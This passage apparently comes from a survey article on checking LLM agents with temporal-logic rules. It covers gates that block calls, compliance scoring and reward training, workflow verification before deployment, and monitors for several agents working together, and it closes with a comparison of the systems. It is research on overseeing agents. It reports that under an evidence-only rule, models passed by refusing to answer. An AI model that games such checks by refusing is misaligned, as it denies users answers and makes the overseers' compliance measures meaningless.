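A gate that blocks forbidden calls does not make the agent less likely to propose one next time. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of rules to score finished runs, block calls, and train the model. Its rules use a version of first-order LTL on finite traces. To check the rule "every search leads to a citation", the software makes one copy of the formula for each search in the trace.

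Every rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

`C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all rules)`

If the refund shop gives its approval rule a weight of 3 and its confirmation rule a weight of 1, an agent that breaks only the confirmation rule scores 0.75. Partial credit matters in training because a model that almost follows the procedure gets a higher reward than one that does not follow it at all.

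The tests use artificial tools with names like `tool_a`, which do simple arithmetic. A program derives the rules for each task from a reference run. These rules are much more detailed than a safety policy. They specify which branch to take, how often to call each tool, and in what order. A warning about a violated rule therefore also gives the agent information about how to do the task.

Elkoussy and Perez tried two kinds of gate. "Block-and-warn" rejects a bad call with a warning but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. "Soft-block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

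| Model | Score, no gate | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Five of the seven models scored higher with block-and-warn, and the two that scored lower had the best scores to begin with. The agents rarely repeated a blocked call, so a warning was usually enough. The stricter gate did worse on average because it ends the run early, and the score counts the remaining steps as violations. Stopping might still be right for a refund. Block-and-warn increased correct answers by only about two percentage points on average.

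Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 simple examples. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was the correctness of the answer and a quarter was similarity to the reference run. They then tested the model on two kinds of procedure absent from the training data. It solved 3 of 39 tasks before training and 18 afterwards, and its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80. On familiar procedures with new tool names, it solved 9 of 39 tasks before training and 24 afterwards.

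So the model learned something more general than a list of tool names. It is unclear how much the temporal rules contributed, since the reward also included the right answer and the reference run. The experiment covered one small model, and training doesn't guarantee that any particular run will follow the rules. A company could use training to make violations rarer and a gate to stop the rest.

A separate experiment shows how a rule can reward the wrong behaviour. The rule required every identifier, file path and number in an answer about a code repository to have appeared in a tool result. When Elkoussy and Perez instructed the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers satisfied the rule. For the two larger models, most of these were refusals, which pass automatically because they contain nothing to check.

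### Checks before deployment and between agents

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that checks workflow graphs before an agent runs. The tool automatically extracts the graphs from four popular agent frameworks, compiles each rule into an automaton, and explores every combination of workflow position and automaton state. If it reaches a violation, it prints the path that leads there. In one test, it found that a review was missing after a draft email, an error that random test runs had not exposed.

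Rules have to fit one of seven forms, such as "never A", "A until B" and "B within k steps of A". Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies and found that all of them fit. They chose the policies themselves, however, and made sure that every form occurred. The forms also have no past operators, which makes preconditions awkward. Their policy for approving software deployments reads

`deploy → F approve`

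A workflow that deploys a change before requesting approval satisfies this. That order is wrong if the purpose is to control changes before they go live.

Xavier and colleagues tested AgentProof on 18 small workflows, which they built partly to contain known defects. It found structural defects, such as a branch with no way out, in five of them, and ten had no step for a human. These counts do not measure how common such defects are in practice. AgentProof assumes that every branch can be taken, so it may report paths that never occur, and the researchers did not measure how often this happens. In one framework, it recognises a human review step by the word "human" in the step's name. The widely quoted speed of under a second for 5,000 steps is for the structural checks. The largest temporal check in the test set explored 24 combinations.

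Several agents working in parallel create a different difficulty, because there is no single trace that all of them can see. In an example from Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, one agent tests a software change, another scans it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer knows only what messages have told it so far. Bollig's logic has the past operators "previous" and "since", and adds an operator `@A`, which refers to the latest event of agent A that the deciding agent can know about. Part of the rule for merging is

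`@Tester((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed)`

According to the tester's latest report, the tests passed and have not failed or restarted since. Another condition checks that the result is for the same version of the change.

Every message carries a count of the events its sender knows about for each agent, along with the current truth values of the rule's parts. The receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig proved that each agent then computes the correct truth value, and checked the proof of the algorithm in Lean. For the merge rule, the monitor takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With eight agents and a rule of 128 comparisons on 128 variables, these figures rise to about 3 milliseconds per event and 58 kilobytes per message.

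Here, the result of a rule selects the next branch of the workflow, such as "merge" or "ask a human", so the agent is never left with a rejected call. But the choice of branch is right only given what the agent knows. If the tests have just failed and the message reporting the failure hasn't arrived, the committer merges the faulty change even though the monitor is working as intended.

According to Xiao and colleagues, ProbGuard intervenes when its learned model of the agent estimates that future risk is above a threshold. It could therefore stop calls that a gate permits only because one unlikely continuation is still safe. Unlike a shield, ProbGuard needs no hand-written model of the environment, but its learned model may become inaccurate after developers change the agent's language model or tools.

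### How the systems compare

| System | Temporal rules | Use of the rules | Main test | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | first-order LTL without "next" | reject a call and have the model write another | live customer service tasks | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ContrAgent | LTLf with counters | block calls, score logs | live tasks on SOPBench, recorded runs elsewhere | Gemini 2.5 Flash in the live test |
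| AgentLTL | first-order LTL on finite traces | score, block and train | artificial arithmetic tools | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 |
| AgentProof | seven fixed forms | check a workflow in advance | 18 workflows built for the test | none |
| Causal Past Logic | "previous", "since" and the latest known event of another agent | choose the next branch | timing, six small programming runs | GPT-6 Astra |

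Agent-C and ContrAgent are the closest competitors. Agent-C can express a single rule that covers every order and can query the shop's database, which the refund shop needs. ContrAgent is far faster, and its time per check does not grow with session length. These studies did not run the two systems on the same live tasks, so their success rates are not comparable.

Most of the rules in these tests, including the τ-bench rule about order details, could be written as ordinary code. A hand-written check would also score 100% if it saw every call and applied the rule correctly. The tests are therefore good evidence for checking rules in software, but much weaker evidence for writing them in temporal logic. The benefits specific to logic appear instead in ContrAgent's search for conflicting contracts, AgentProof's check of all paths, and AgentLTL's reuse of one rule set.

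All of these systems also depend on a closed set of tools, so they would not suit an agent with a command line. None of the systems in the table solves the game between agent and environment, so none can guarantee that an agent will always have a permitted next step. Causal Past Logic comes nearest to generating a controller, since its framework derives each agent's program from an overall workflow, but a programmer has to write that workflow.

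Only one small test has used a model from late 2026. Bollig had GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, write two short workflows from English descriptions, three times each. All six attempts worked. The harder task needed the operator "since", which the guide for coding agents did not explain. In one run, the model first applied it to the wrong agent's history, then found the mistake with tests it had written. This suggests that current models can learn an unfamiliar temporal language from its documentation, at least for a single rule.

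Newer models will probably break fewer rules on their own. In the recorded SOPBench runs, Xiao and colleagues found 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 by GPT-5. A gate would then have fewer violations to stop in ordinary use and would be useful mainly in rare or deliberate cases, such as when customers tried to cheat Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The people who built each system also ran its tests. Dantas and colleagues place AgentSpec, an older and better-known system, in a group of 14 studies that used curated benchmarks, covered few domains and had no independent replication. The studies here have the same limitations. They used benchmarks, simulated customers and workflows written for the tests, and none measured an agent serving real customers. Sponsio's software suggests that a company sees a market for such rules, but it does not show how many agents run under them.
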